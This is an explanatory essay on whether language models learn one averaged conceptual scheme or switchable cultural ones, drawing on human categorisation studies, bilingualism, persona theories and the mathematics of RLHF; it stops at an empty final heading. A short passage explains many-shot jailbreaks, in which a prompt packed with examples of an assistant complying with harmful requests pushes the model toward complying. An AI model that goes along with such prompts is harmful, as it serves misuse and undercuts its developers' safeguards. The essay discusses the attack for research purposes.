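# Do language models hold one averaged conceptual scheme or many switchable cultural ones?

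## The question and how its possible answers differ

Large language models learn to produce text from an enormous body of human writing, and the people who wrote it do not all categorize things in the same way. In *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, Verheyen and Storms (2013) asked 250 first-year psychology students in Belgium to mark each of 24 activities as a sport or not a sport. The students all knew the word "sport" and presumably used it with one another every week without trouble, but a statistical analysis of their answers split them into two groups, of 51% and 49%. One group was more likely to call darts a sport than hiking, and the other was more likely to call hiking a sport than darts.

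A language model's training text includes writing by both kinds of people. When a user asks whether darts is a sport, the model might give a compromise between the two groups' answers. Verheyen and Storms got a similar compromise when they treated all 250 students as a single group, because the predicted rate of "yes" for darts fell between the rates of the two real groups. The model's answer might instead depend on who seems to be asking, or on whom the user tells it to imitate.

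The averaged-scheme hypothesis is that a model has one set of categories, blended from many people's, which it uses in every context. The switchable-schemes hypothesis is that a model has several sets of categories, and context selects among them. Which hypothesis is right matters little for classifying darts, but people also differ over what counts as an insult or a fair share. In those cases, the answer bears on alignment by default, the claim that ordinary training on human data will give AI systems roughly the values we want, with little extra work. Such training could give a model a single blend of people's categories of fairness or the whole collection.

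### Concepts and conceptual schemes

A category is a class of things that people treat as alike, such as chairs. *Cultural Evolution of Categorization* (2018) uses "concept" to mean the psychological representation of a category, which lets a person judge whether a new object belongs to it. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) divides a concept into an intension, the set of properties characteristic of the category (for a chair, perhaps a seat, a back and room for one person), and an extension, the set of things the concept applies to. The extension has no sharp boundary. Most people agree that an apple is a better example of a fruit than a tomato is, and some would not count the tomato as a fruit.

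Verheyen and Storms designed their analysis to separate two reasons people can disagree about an extension. They may use different criteria, as when one person looks for physical effort in a sport and another for rules and competition. Or they may share a criterion but draw the line in different places, so that hiking is strenuous enough for one and not for the other. People who differ only in their cut-offs rank the candidates in the same order, whereas different criteria change the order, as happened with darts and hiking.

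People rarely notice that they understand the same word differently. According to *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, they are strongly biased toward assuming that others share their understanding. Writers therefore seldom explain which concept of a sport they have in mind, and a model in training has to infer it, if it can, from indirect signs such as the language, the subject or the tone.

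A conceptual scheme is the way a person, group or model sorts things into categories and relates those categories to one another and to good and bad. It involves many concepts and covers questions such as whether a stool is a chair, whether a chair is furniture, and whether it is rude to stay seated while an older person stands.

*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson 1974) argues that nobody can make good sense of rival conceptual schemes. Davidson identified a scheme with a language, or with a set of languages that translate into one another. A different scheme would then have to be a language that is largely true but untranslatable into ours, and he argued that we cannot understand truth in a foreign language apart from translating it. He thought partial failures of translation could not establish a different scheme either. To interpret a speaker at all, we must assume that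 most of her beliefs are true, and when a difference remains, no principle forces us to attribute it to her concepts rather than her beliefs. For example, if a companion sees a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl", he may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, or he may use the word differently. Davidson concluded that we cannot intelligibly say either that schemes are different or that they are one, which would count against both hypotheses about language models.

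The reply is that the question about models assumes far less than the idea Davidson attacked. He granted that breakdowns in translation are clear enough when they are "local enough", because everything around them translates. The disagreement over darts is local in this sense. The two groups of students ranked the 24 activities very similarly, with a correlation of 0.91, and we can explain their differences in plain English. Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, goes further and rejects the identification of schemes with languages. Wang argues that nobody seriously thinks all Chinese speakers inherit one scheme merely because they speak Chinese. This matters for experiments on models, because asking a question in Chinese may change the answer even if there is no single Chinese scheme. The yawl example still has some force, because one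 changed answer cannot show whether the model now sorts boats differently or only uses a word differently.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every next token, which may be a piece of a word). Training by next-word prediction adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the words that really came next in human text receive higher probabilities. A base model has had only this training. Software produces a whole answer by sampling, which means drawing a word according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, about six samples in ten will be "yes". If the software is set to take the most probable word every time, the same model will always answer "yes". An experimenter who sees no variety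 in a model's answers should check that setting first.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, usually with example answers and ratings of the model's own answers. Post-training may narrow the range of the model's outputs. The extreme case is mode collapse, in which a model gives the most common answer almost every time, even though people give several.

A cue is anything in the prompt that could select a scheme, such as the prompt's language, a nationality it mentions, or an identity it assigns. A persona prompt is a cue that instructs the model to answer as a particular person or kind of person, for example a retired carpenter from Osaka.

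Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations, such as whether a sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it. In steering, researchers add a vector (a list of numbers) to the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

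### Two groups, one chair and four models

Suppose two groups of equal size look at the same odd piece of furniture. Members of the first group call it a chair 90% of the time, and members of the second do so 30% of the time. Across both groups, the rate is 60%.

A standard calculation divides the disagreement into a part within groups and a part between them. Each answer scores 1 for "chair" and 0 for "not a chair". If the rate of "chair" is *p*, the variance of the answers is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when everyone agrees and highest, at 0.25, when answers split evenly. (Twice the variance is the chance that two answers drawn at random disagree.) For everybody together, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the first group and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the second, so the average within a group is 0.15. The remaining 0.09 is the variance between the groups, since each group's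 rate is 0.3 away from the overall 0.6, and 0.3 squared is 0.09.

The 0.15 measures within-group spread, or how much answers differ among members of one group. The 0.09 measures between-group shift, or how far the typical answer moves from one group to the other. For a model, cues take the place of groups. Spread is how much its answers vary under one cue, and shift is how far its typical answer moves when the cue changes. Four imaginary models each receive a cue for the first group and then a cue for the second, equally often.

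| Model | "Chair" under first cue | "Chair" under second cue | Variance within cues | Variance between cues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful (same as the people) | 90% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Blended | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Collapsed | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricaturing | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The blended and collapsed models both have an averaged scheme, since neither responds to the cue. The blended model gives a mixture of answers that resembles the whole population but neither of its groups, while the collapsed model always gives the same answer. The faithful and caricaturing models both have switchable schemes, but the caricaturing model distorts the groups in two ways. Caricature means exaggerating the difference between a group and everyone else, and here the gap grows from 60 percentage points to 100. The model also flattens each group,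 which means it portrays the members as more alike than they are. It leaves out the one in ten who would dissent in the first group and the three in ten who would in the second.

Total spread identifies the collapsed model but barely separates the faithful, blended and caricaturing models, whose totals are 0.24, 0.24 and 0.25. Even the 0.01 difference depends on the percentages in this example. If the groups had called the object a chair 80% and 20% of the time, all three totals would be exactly 0.25. So an experimenter who pools answers from many prompts and finds a human-like amount of disagreement has learned very little about whether the model switches.

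The caricaturing model varies little under each cue, but its answers change as much as possible when the cue changes. Such a model is easy to produce. A model that always gives the majority answer of the whole population will say "chair" every time, which is the collapsed model. If it instead gives the majority answer of whichever group is cued, it will say "chair" for the first group and "not a chair" for the second, which is the caricature. Mode collapse is therefore compatible with either hypothesis. A model that gives the same answer a hundred times to a question without any cue may have a single scheme, or it may have several and a strong default.

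The example uses equal groups for simplicity. If nine-tenths of the training text came from the first group, a blend in proportion to the text would produce "chair" 84% of the time (0.9 × 90% plus 0.1 × 30%). This model would have an averaged scheme, but its outputs would be hard to distinguish from those of a model that had learned only the first group's concept.

### Five things to measure

Within-group spread is measured by asking a model the same question many times under one cue and comparing the variety of its answers with that of real group members. This comparison is complicated by the fact that a group's answers can vary within individuals as well as between them. *Shades of confusion* (2021), on the colours people associate with words such as "lemon" and "fairness", points out that earlier studies had left it unclear whether variability arises inside individuals or only across the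 population. A rate of 90% could mean that nine people in ten always call the object a chair, or that every person does so nine times in ten. Similarly, repeated answers to a single question cannot distinguish a model that settles on one of two schemes for each conversation from a model with one blurred category, but answers to several questions within one conversation might. The first model's answers should be consistent with one another, as the students' answers tended to be when they accepted darts more readily than hiking or hiking more readily than darts, while the second model's answers need not be.

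To measure between-group shift, the experimenter changes the cue and holds the rest of the prompt fixed. Irrelevant changes to the prompt, such as a rewording, can also change a model's answers, so the shift has to be larger than the effect of such changes. Otherwise, there is no behavioural evidence of switching, at least for the cues and categories tested.

A shift also has to be accurate, which neither variance in the table measures. Suppose a fifth model reverses the groups, answering "chair" 30% of the time under the first cue and 90% under the second. Its variances would be 0.15 and 0.09, the same as the people's, but it would be wrong about both groups. Only answers from real members of each group can reveal this error, or show that a shift of 60 points is correct and one of 100 is exaggerated.

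A model that had a group's conceptual scheme would sort unfamiliar objects as the group would. Reproducing the group's known opinions about beanbags and bar stools is weaker evidence, because the model could have picked those up from its training text. If a cue makes the model more likely to output "chair" for every object alike, it has probably moved a cut-off. If the cue makes "chair" more likely for some objects and less likely for others, and real members of the group reorder the same objects in the same way, that is much better evidence that the cue brought in different criteria.

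The last measurement is of activations, and its result can differ from those of the other four. *The Relation of Similarity to Naming* compared how Chinese and English speakers judged sixty common containers, such as bottles and jars. The two groups grouped the containers under names differently but largely agreed on how similar the containers were. A model could likewise have one internal arrangement of objects for all cues and attach different names to it at a late step. Its answers would then switch while most of the underlying representation stayed the same. To test for this, researchers can train a probe for "counts as a chair" on activations under one cue and see whether it still works under another. Steering can then give some evidence about cause. Researchers can calculate the average change in activations from the first cue to the second and add it to the activations under the first.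 If the model begins to sort new objects as it does under the second cue, that difference contributes to the sorting. If its answers do not change, the difference may reflect only which group the prompt named.

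## How concepts vary between people and within bilingual people

The variety in a model's answers means little without a human figure to compare it with. For everyday nouns, some of the most direct figures come from *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which estimated how many versions of a concept such as "finch" exist in a population. Its analysis could find any number of groups, whereas Verheyen and Storms had split their students into two.

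### Counting the versions of a concept

The researchers recruited 1,799 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Half of them judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each participant received one target, such as the finch, and answered questions like whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. The nine other animals in the set make 36 pairs, so each person answered 36 questions about one concept. The task tests how people relate finches to other animals, which is part of a conceptual scheme, but not which birds they would call finches.

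Marti and colleagues asked each question twice so they could check whether people disagreed with one another or were just inconsistent in their own answers. Participants gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. The researchers estimated that agreement between different people averaged only 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts. They conclude that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree on a typical judgement.

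The 50% figure should be treated with some caution. If a share *p* of people choose one of two possible answers, two random people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one half. Plain agreement rates therefore could not be as low as 33%, and they could average 50% only if people split nearly evenly on every question. But on some questions in the study, more than 80% of people agreed. Marti and colleagues presumably calculated something stricter than plain agreement. Their estimates of the number of concepts do not depend on this figure.

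Marti and colleagues made those estimates with a statistical procedure that sorts the people who judged the same target into clusters and treats each cluster as one version of the concept. The procedure favors fewer clusters by using the Chinese restaurant process, in which people enter one at a time and sit at tables that represent clusters. A newcomer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there. With 89 people seated, this rule alone gives the ninetieth only a one in 90 chance of opening a new table. But the procedure also expects people at the same table to give similar answers. Marti and colleagues set the expected agreement at 88%, the rate at which individuals agreed with themselves, so extra tables tend to open only when people disagree more than ordinary inconsistency would explain.

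This is a demanding standard. Participants saw both copies of a question in one sitting, and if they would have been less consistent a week later, some of the clusters should probably merge. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024), which examines whether language models capture this human diversity, raises the related worry that measuring diversity by a whole population's variability assumes people are quite certain of their own concepts, when they may not be.

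With about 90 people per target, the procedure found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. A larger sample would presumably turn up more, so Marti and colleagues estimated how many with a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. If an ecologist catches many species only once, she has probably missed many others. Suppose the procedure finds ten versions of "finch", four held by one person each and two held by two people each. The basic formula squares the number of versions held by one person and divides by twice the number held by two. This gives 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 unseen versions, for a total of about 14. Using a refined form of the formula, the researchers estimated that the wider population has up to about 50 versions of some concepts.

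A large number of versions would matter little if nearly everyone had the same one. The chance that two random participants fell into the same cluster was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians. For at least one animal, then, most pairs of people shared a concept, but this wasn't true of any politician.

A second experiment used questions about features instead of similarity and produced similar numbers. A small group listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and 1,000 new participants answered questions such as whether a finch is smart. Their answers formed 6 to 11 clusters per animal and 6 to 16 per politician. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The researchers acknowledge that people who disagree about this might have the same idea of seals and different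 ideas of gracefulness, a problem much like Davidson's difficulty with the yawl.

In the first experiment, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. They guessed about two-thirds almost regardless of how many actually agreed. Even when almost nobody else had given the same answer, most participants believed they were in the majority. Their guesses rose only when actual agreement was above roughly 80%. People's claims about what everybody thinks are therefore a poor guide to how much people differ, and a model could learn the same error from text containing such claims.

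All of this variation came from people in one country answering in one language, and Marti and colleagues call their participants relatively homogeneous. A prompt to answer as an American therefore doesn't specify which of several concepts of a finch the model should use. A model that always used the same one in response to that prompt would miss the variation among Americans, even if it switched perfectly between American concepts and everyone else's.

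### One set of categories or two

A bilingual person learns words from two communities, and so resembles a language model trained on many languages more than a monolingual person does. Linguists distinguish compound, coordinate and subordinate bilingualism by how the person connects words with concepts. Dutch speakers can call both a wine bottle and a baby's bottle a *fles*, while in French the first is a *bouteille* and the second a *biberon*.

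A compound bilingual has one concept for both Dutch *fles* and French *bouteille*. She might be tempted to call a baby's bottle a *bouteille*, or hesitate to call it a *fles*. A coordinate bilingual has two concepts and applies each word to the same objects as other speakers of that language do. A subordinate bilingual understands the words of her weaker language through those of her stronger one. If her stronger language is Dutch, *bouteille* means *fles* to her, so she applies the French word too widely while her Dutch stays normal.

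Compound bilingualism resembles the averaged-scheme hypothesis, and coordinate bilingualism resembles the switchable-schemes hypothesis. A model that answers in many languages but sorts things by the categories of just one, such as English, would resemble subordinate bilingualism.

Ameel, Storms and colleagues (2005), in *How Bilinguals Solve the Naming Problem*, tested how far bilinguals merge the categories of their two languages. They showed pictures of household containers and dishes to Belgians who spoke essentially only Dutch, to others who spoke essentially only French, and to bilinguals, who named the objects in both languages. The two-pattern hypothesis predicts that bilinguals will name objects in each language just as its monolingual speakers do. The strong one-pattern hypothesis predicts that they will divide up the objects identically in both languages, with only the words differing.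 The bilinguals' two naming patterns were more alike than those of the two monolingual groups, but not identical.

This partial convergence seems to persist or grow as bilinguals develop, which suggests that it isn't a learner's confusion that experience clears up. Malt, Storms and Ameel (2015), in *Development of cross-language lexical influence*, found that Dutch-French bilinguals start out with separate naming patterns, much as monolinguals do, and that convergence becomes more important later in development. White, Malt and colleagues, in *Later lexical development in bilinguals*, asked children in six age groups who had learned both languages simultaneously to name nearly 200 household containers. The children's group-level naming patterns converged at every age. The two studies therefore differ on whether the patterns converge in the early years.

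Partial convergence in a group average doesn't show that individual bilinguals partly merged their categories, though. The group would also look half merged if half of them had merged their categories completely and the other half had kept them entirely separate. The experiments also concern only names, which are one part of a conceptual scheme. The Belgian bilinguals may have had a single mental arrangement of containers all along, like the one that Chinese and English speakers largely shared, and changed only which objects they used each word for.

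### Cultural frame switching

Having to answer in French is an obvious cue. Psychologists who study cultural frame switching use subtler cues, such as a picture of a flag, and test whether people familiar with two cultures then judge things more like members of one of those cultures.

In a common test, people explain why a cartoon fish moves as it does near a group of other fish. Morris and Peng reported in 1994 that American students tended to prefer internal causes (the fish is leading the others), while Chinese students tended to prefer external ones (the others are chasing it). The two groups did not differ when the moving objects were a circle and a rectangle.

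Hong, Morris and colleagues (2000), in *Multicultural Minds*, proposed that one person can hold implicit theories from more than one culture, and that whichever theory is most accessible at the time guides how that person interprets events. They showed Hong Kong students images of either Chinese or Western culture, then asked them to explain a fish's behavior. Students who had seen the Chinese images gave more explanations based on causes outside the fish. The proposal is close to the switchable-schemes hypothesis applied to people, but the experiment had only 75 participants.

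Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, found the effect again in 107 students in Hong Kong. On a five-point scale where higher scores mean more internal explanations, students averaged 3.24 after seeing American images (Abraham Lincoln, the US Capitol) and 2.70 after Chinese ones (Confucius, the Great Wall). Among 272 students in mainland China, the averages were 3.33 and 2.96. All four averages are close to the midpoint, so the images shifted the students' explanations without reversing them.

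The researchers also tested older adults in mainland China, born before the country began to open up in 1978, and found no effect. This helps rule out the possibility that some feature of the pictures, such as how crowded they are, influences anyone who sees them. But the older adults also had less formal education than the students, so the difference between the groups may not be due only to exposure to Western culture.

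A second measure is harder to reconcile with the theory. Participants rated how far they see themselves as changeable and tolerant of contradiction, an outlook earlier research had found to be more common in East Asia. Chinese images should have strengthened this outlook, but the mainland students scored higher after American images (4.92 on a seven-point scale) than after Chinese ones (4.69). Wang and colleagues suggest that American images remind Chinese students of their conflicting identities. They may be right, and the questionnaire had low reliability, but if the images had activated a whole cultural scheme, both measures should have shifted toward the same culture.

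Some evidence also suggests that a person's history affects whether she switches. According to Wang and colleagues, Martin and Shao found in 2016 that people who grew up with two cultures from early childhood explained events in the same way whichever culture the experimenters had reminded them of. People who had encountered their second culture later did switch. Martin and Shao proposed that early mixing produces a single hybrid way of interpreting events, whereas later or separate exposure produces two. This resembles the contrast between compound and coordinate bilinguals. The Hong Kong results fit this explanation poorly, since students there meet both Chinese and Western culture from a young age yet appeared to switch.

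The larger problem is that other researchers consistently failed to reproduce the effect in six preregistered experiments in Hong Kong, with 2,671 participants in all. They recruited a more diverse group of adults, made group membership more salient, and fixed the language of the materials (English in one experiment, Chinese in another), all of which might have helped the effect appear. Wang and colleagues did not preregister their own experiments, which would have meant committing to a design and analysis before collecting the data.

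A related effect, self-construal priming, also failed in a preregistered test. In self-construal priming, experimenters lead people to think of themselves either as independent individuals or as members of a group. *Self-construal priming does not shift self-descriptions, value endorsement, or social obligation judgment* (Wu, 2021) reports this failure and contrasts two ways in which culture might influence people. Culture might form lasting habits of thought, or it might only change which thoughts come to mind most easily at a given moment. Priming experiments depend on momentary changes, so their failures weaken the case for such changes but do not count against lasting habits.

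Hong Kong has changed a lot since the 1990s, so its residents may no longer be bicultural in the way the original students were. That could explain the six failures, but it does not explain why Wang and colleagues found such a large effect in the same city. The preregistered experiments had about 25 times as many participants as Wang and colleagues' Hong Kong sample and left less room for choosing an analysis after seeing the results, so they deserve more weight. Cultural images probably have little or no effect on how people explain a fish's behaviour.

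The naming of containers is therefore the better evidence for switching in humans. A typical Dutch-French bilingual sorts some objects differently when she changes language, but the difference is smaller than between a Dutch monolingual and a French one. She has neither a single averaged scheme nor two fully separate ones. If a multilingual model's Dutch and French categories are also more alike than those of monolingual speakers, the model has blended them to some extent. Researchers who compare it only with monolinguals would count this as a failure to represent either group, even though a human bilingual would fail the same test.

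## What training on human text and human ratings should produce

The Belgian bilinguals learned their words from two communities and partly merged the categories. A language model learns from far more communities, but its training procedures are simple enough that we can calculate what they would produce if they worked perfectly. Training to predict text should produce switchable schemes. Training on human ratings can then turn those schemes into one averaged scheme or into caricatures, depending on what the raters favour.

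### Predicting text by many people

Suppose the writers of the training text belong to different groups, and a prompt leaves some doubt about which group its writer came from. The probability of an answer is then

*p*(answer | prompt) = Σ *p*(group | prompt) × *p*(answer | prompt, group),

where the bar means "given" and Σ means adding up over all the groups. In words, take each group's rate of giving the answer, weight it by the probability that the writer belongs to that group, and add up the results. This is a rule of probability and holds for any way of dividing writers into groups. The score that developers use in next-word training is best when the model's probabilities match the real ones, so a perfect predictor would obey the formula.

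In the earlier example, members of two equal groups call an odd piece of furniture a chair 90% and 30% of the time, respectively. If the prompt gives no clue about the writer's group, a perfect predictor gives "chair" a probability of 60%, just like the blended model. If the prompt makes it 95% certain that the writer belongs to the first group, the probability rises to 87% (0.95 × 90% plus 0.05 × 30%). With the same certainty about the second group, it falls to 33%.

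We can also calculate how much a model gains by using such cues. Training lowers a model's average surprise, which is −log₂ *p* bits when the model gave the next word a probability *p*. A probability of 50% gives a surprise of one bit, and 25% gives two. A model that always gives "chair" 60% averages 0.97 bits on this furniture. A model that uses the cues to identify the group, and gives 90% or 30% accordingly, averages 0.68. Training therefore pushes a model toward switching wherever the text contains usable cues.

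Text prediction also pushes the model away from caricature. A model that gave "chair" 99% under the first cue and 1% under the second would average 1.34 bits of loss. That is worse than ignoring the cue, because people in the second group say "chair" 30% of the time. Text prediction alone should therefore produce something close to the faithful model.

A writer's earlier word choices can also be a cue to her group. If she has already called one such object a chair, the odds that she belongs to the first group are 90 to 30, or three to one. The probability that she will call the next one a chair then rises from 60% to 75%, assuming her first answer tells us nothing beyond her group. So a perfect predictor's answers would be fairly consistent within a document even though they varied between documents.

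Cues that look irrelevant can change the values a model expresses. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT a questionnaire about ten personal values, each time preceded by the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a music genre. The choice of genre significantly changed every value except power. If people who write about gospel and people who write about heavy metal express different values, a good predictor of text should respond to the genre. But the scores also changed when the researchers rewrote the questions as computer code, and it is hard to see which group of people the code format would point to.

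Real models fall short of the perfect predictor, probably most of all for rare groups. Suppose a model uses the first group's rate of 90% for the second group, whose true rate is 30%. This adds about 1.5 bits to the model's average loss on the second group's answers. The average loss over all answers rises by 0.75 bits if that group wrote half the text, but by only 0.0015 bits if it wrote one text in a thousand. When the group is that rare, a model with limited capacity can gain more by improving almost anything else. The model also needs stronger cues to recognize writers from a rare group. If a group wrote one text in a thousand, a phrase 100 times as common in its writing as elsewhere would raise the probability that the writer belongs to it to only about 9%.

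Groups that outsiders write about have a different problem. The formula depends on who wrote the text, whereas a persona prompt usually names a person the text is about. An English prompt about a retired carpenter from Osaka resembles novels and travel articles about Japan more than anything an Osaka carpenter wrote. A perfect predictor would continue it as those outsiders would, including any oversimplification or caricature. More training on the same text would not correct this, because the model would already predict that text well. A prompt in Japanese might work better, though Japanese novelists may also know little about carpenters.

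### Models as simulators of characters

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the pseudonymous writer janus made an influential case for thinking of language models as simulators. A model of physics can simulate a person with goals or a falling rock without being either, and a language model can similarly produce the words of a nurse or a swindler. *Janus Simulators* explains that earlier writers on AI safety had imagined an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions, and that janus argued language models are none of these.

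Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a language model to a player in twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and must stick to it, but a language model never commits to one. It only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, so several objects can remain possible late in the game. They think the same is true of characters, and that the set of possible characters shrinks as the conversation goes on. In the mixture formula, characters would take the place of groups, and each turn would change their weights.

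Shanahan and colleagues add that they are not claiming that the characters are explicitly represented inside the model. The mixture formula also describes only outputs, so a model's outputs could match it whether the model has one internal arrangement of objects or several.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on the alignment blog of Claude's developer, Anthropic, extends the simulator view to post-training. On this account, a base model has learned a probability distribution over characters, including many possible versions of the Assistant, the character whose replies developers train. Each training example is then evidence about what the Assistant is like, and it shifts probability toward the versions that would have given that reply.

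This would explain why narrow training can have broad effects. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it could then claim that the United States has 38 states. The training examples didn't mention states, but people who used those names mostly lived in the nineteenth century. If conceptual schemes behave similarly, training the Assistant on examples of how to sort furniture could also shift its other judgements toward those of people who sort furniture that way. This could take only a few examples. The answer "chair" is three times as likely from the first group as from the second, so ten such answers, treated as independent evidence, would turn even odds into about 59,000 to one (3^10) in favour of the first group.

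According to *The Persona Selection Model*, post-training still leaves a distribution over characters, which the prompt can shift further. Marks and colleagues use this to explain many-shot jailbreaks, in which a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. On their account, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. They are unsure how complete their account is, and they admit that it is often hard to decide whether a behaviour supports it, because almost any odd behaviour would be typical of some character.

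### Maximising ratings

In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards. Without any other constraint, the language model would maximize its reward by giving the highest-rated answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

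Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the old model. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old probability. If nothing has changed, the average is zero. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This requires the reward minus β × log(new probability / old probability) to be the same for every answer, which gives

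new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The probabilities then need rescaling so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose a model says "chair" 60% of the time and "not a chair" 40%, "chair" earns a reward 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of "chair" by exp(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148, from 1.5 to one to about 223 to one. The split becomes 99.6% to 0.4%. With a β of 1, it would be only 71% to 29%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that under commonly used settings, the ideal result of training is a model whose answers are nearly all the same, so a collapsed model has learned what its developers asked for. The paper gives 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that value, a reward difference of 0.005 has the same effect as a difference of 0.5 when β is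 0.1.

If both answers earn the same reward, the split stays at 60% to 40%. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so its effect on switching depends on whether the ratings vary with the cue. The table shows how often the model would say "chair" after training, with the same reward difference and β as before.

| Answer the ratings favour | No cue | First group's cue | Second group's cue |
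|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (same as before training) | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| "Chair", whatever the cue | 99.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| The majority answer of whichever group is cued | 99.6% | 99.9% | 0.3% |

If raters favour "chair" regardless of the cue, training on their ratings almost eliminates switching and produces an averaged scheme. Training produces the caricaturing model when raters prefer the answer that fits the cue, because the formula exaggerates that preference.

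Real training may not preserve a split between equally rated answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with very simple language models that choose each word based only on the previous one. All valid answers earned the same reward, so the formula would have kept their proportions the same. With a β of 0.02, training from eight random starting models produced valid answers 99.6% of the time on average, but with very little variety. Models of the same kind could have come much closer to the intended mix. Large language models are far more flexible, so the problem may be milder for them.

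### Ratings from people who disagree

The table assumes that ratings consistently favour one answer, but raters often disagree. In two early projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, pairs of raters agreed 68% and 72% of the time. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each answer by the average probability that raters prefer it to another answer.

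For example, suppose two people earn $100 together, and one did three-quarters of the work. 60% of raters like a 75/25 split best, followed by a 62/38 compromise and then equal shares. The other 40% like the compromise best, followed by equal shares and then 75/25. Raters prefer 75/25 to each alternative 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. They prefer the compromise to 75/25 only 40% of the time but always prefer it to equal shares, so its count is 0.7. Equal shares gets 0.2. The compromise wins, although most raters prefer 75/25. If the majority dishonestly ranked the compromise last, 75/25 would win, which illustrates why Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

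The reward model thus has one ranking of fair shares for everybody, and maximising reward would make the language model recommend the compromise nearly every time. This applies only when the prompt doesn't identify the rater's culture, because otherwise the reward model can learn a different ranking for each culture.

Pooled comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on ratings from mostly high-income students. These students would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. This slightly improves the answers for most users but greatly harms the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover people's average strength of preference from such comparisons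 alone. The ranking does match the average if disagreement is random and affects every answer alike. Differences between conceptual schemes are unlikely to meet that condition, because they make particular groups favour particular answers.

The disagreement is still detectable in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer rather than one. They trained it separately on helpfulness ratings, harmlessness ratings, and an unlabeled mixture of both. In one version, differences between the answers accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in estimated scores on the separate sets, but only 53% on the mixture. A developer could use a drop like this to find questions on which raters apply different standards.

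Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters may also share a preference for typical text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues tested for this preference in ratings using 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and were rated equally correct. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more probable under a base model.

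Zhang and colleagues model the reward as true quality plus α × log(old probability), where α measures the bias toward typical text. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Among equally good answers, this reward makes the new probability proportional to the old one raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the power is 6.7, and a 60% to 40% split between two such answers becomes about 94% to 6%. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, since a sensible β depends on the scale of the rewards. The estimates of α may also be too high, because one of two equally correct answers can be clearer, and clearer answers may also be more probable.

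The old probability in this calculation depends on the prompt, so the bias should act separately under each cue. It would raise "chair" from 90% to nearly 100% under the first cue and lower it from 30% to about 0.3% under the second. A preference for typical text therefore produces a caricature if raters judge what is typical of the cued group. If they judge by what is typical in their own lives, the preference moves the model toward a single scheme, probably close to the raters' own. Korbak and colleagues noted in 2022 that most studies recruited raters from the United States alone or from the United States and Southeast Asia.

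However, ratings may not cause most of the narrowing. Before using ratings, developers usually train the model on example answers. This is still text prediction, so a perfect learner would copy whatever variety the examples contain. Consistent with this, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that training on examples can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the dataset. But when Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, compared successive stages of three openly published training pipelines, training on examples produced the largest shift toward the answers that most models share. Most likely, the examples themselves were narrow, or they selected one character, as Marks and colleagues suggest.

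### Whether the other schemes survive

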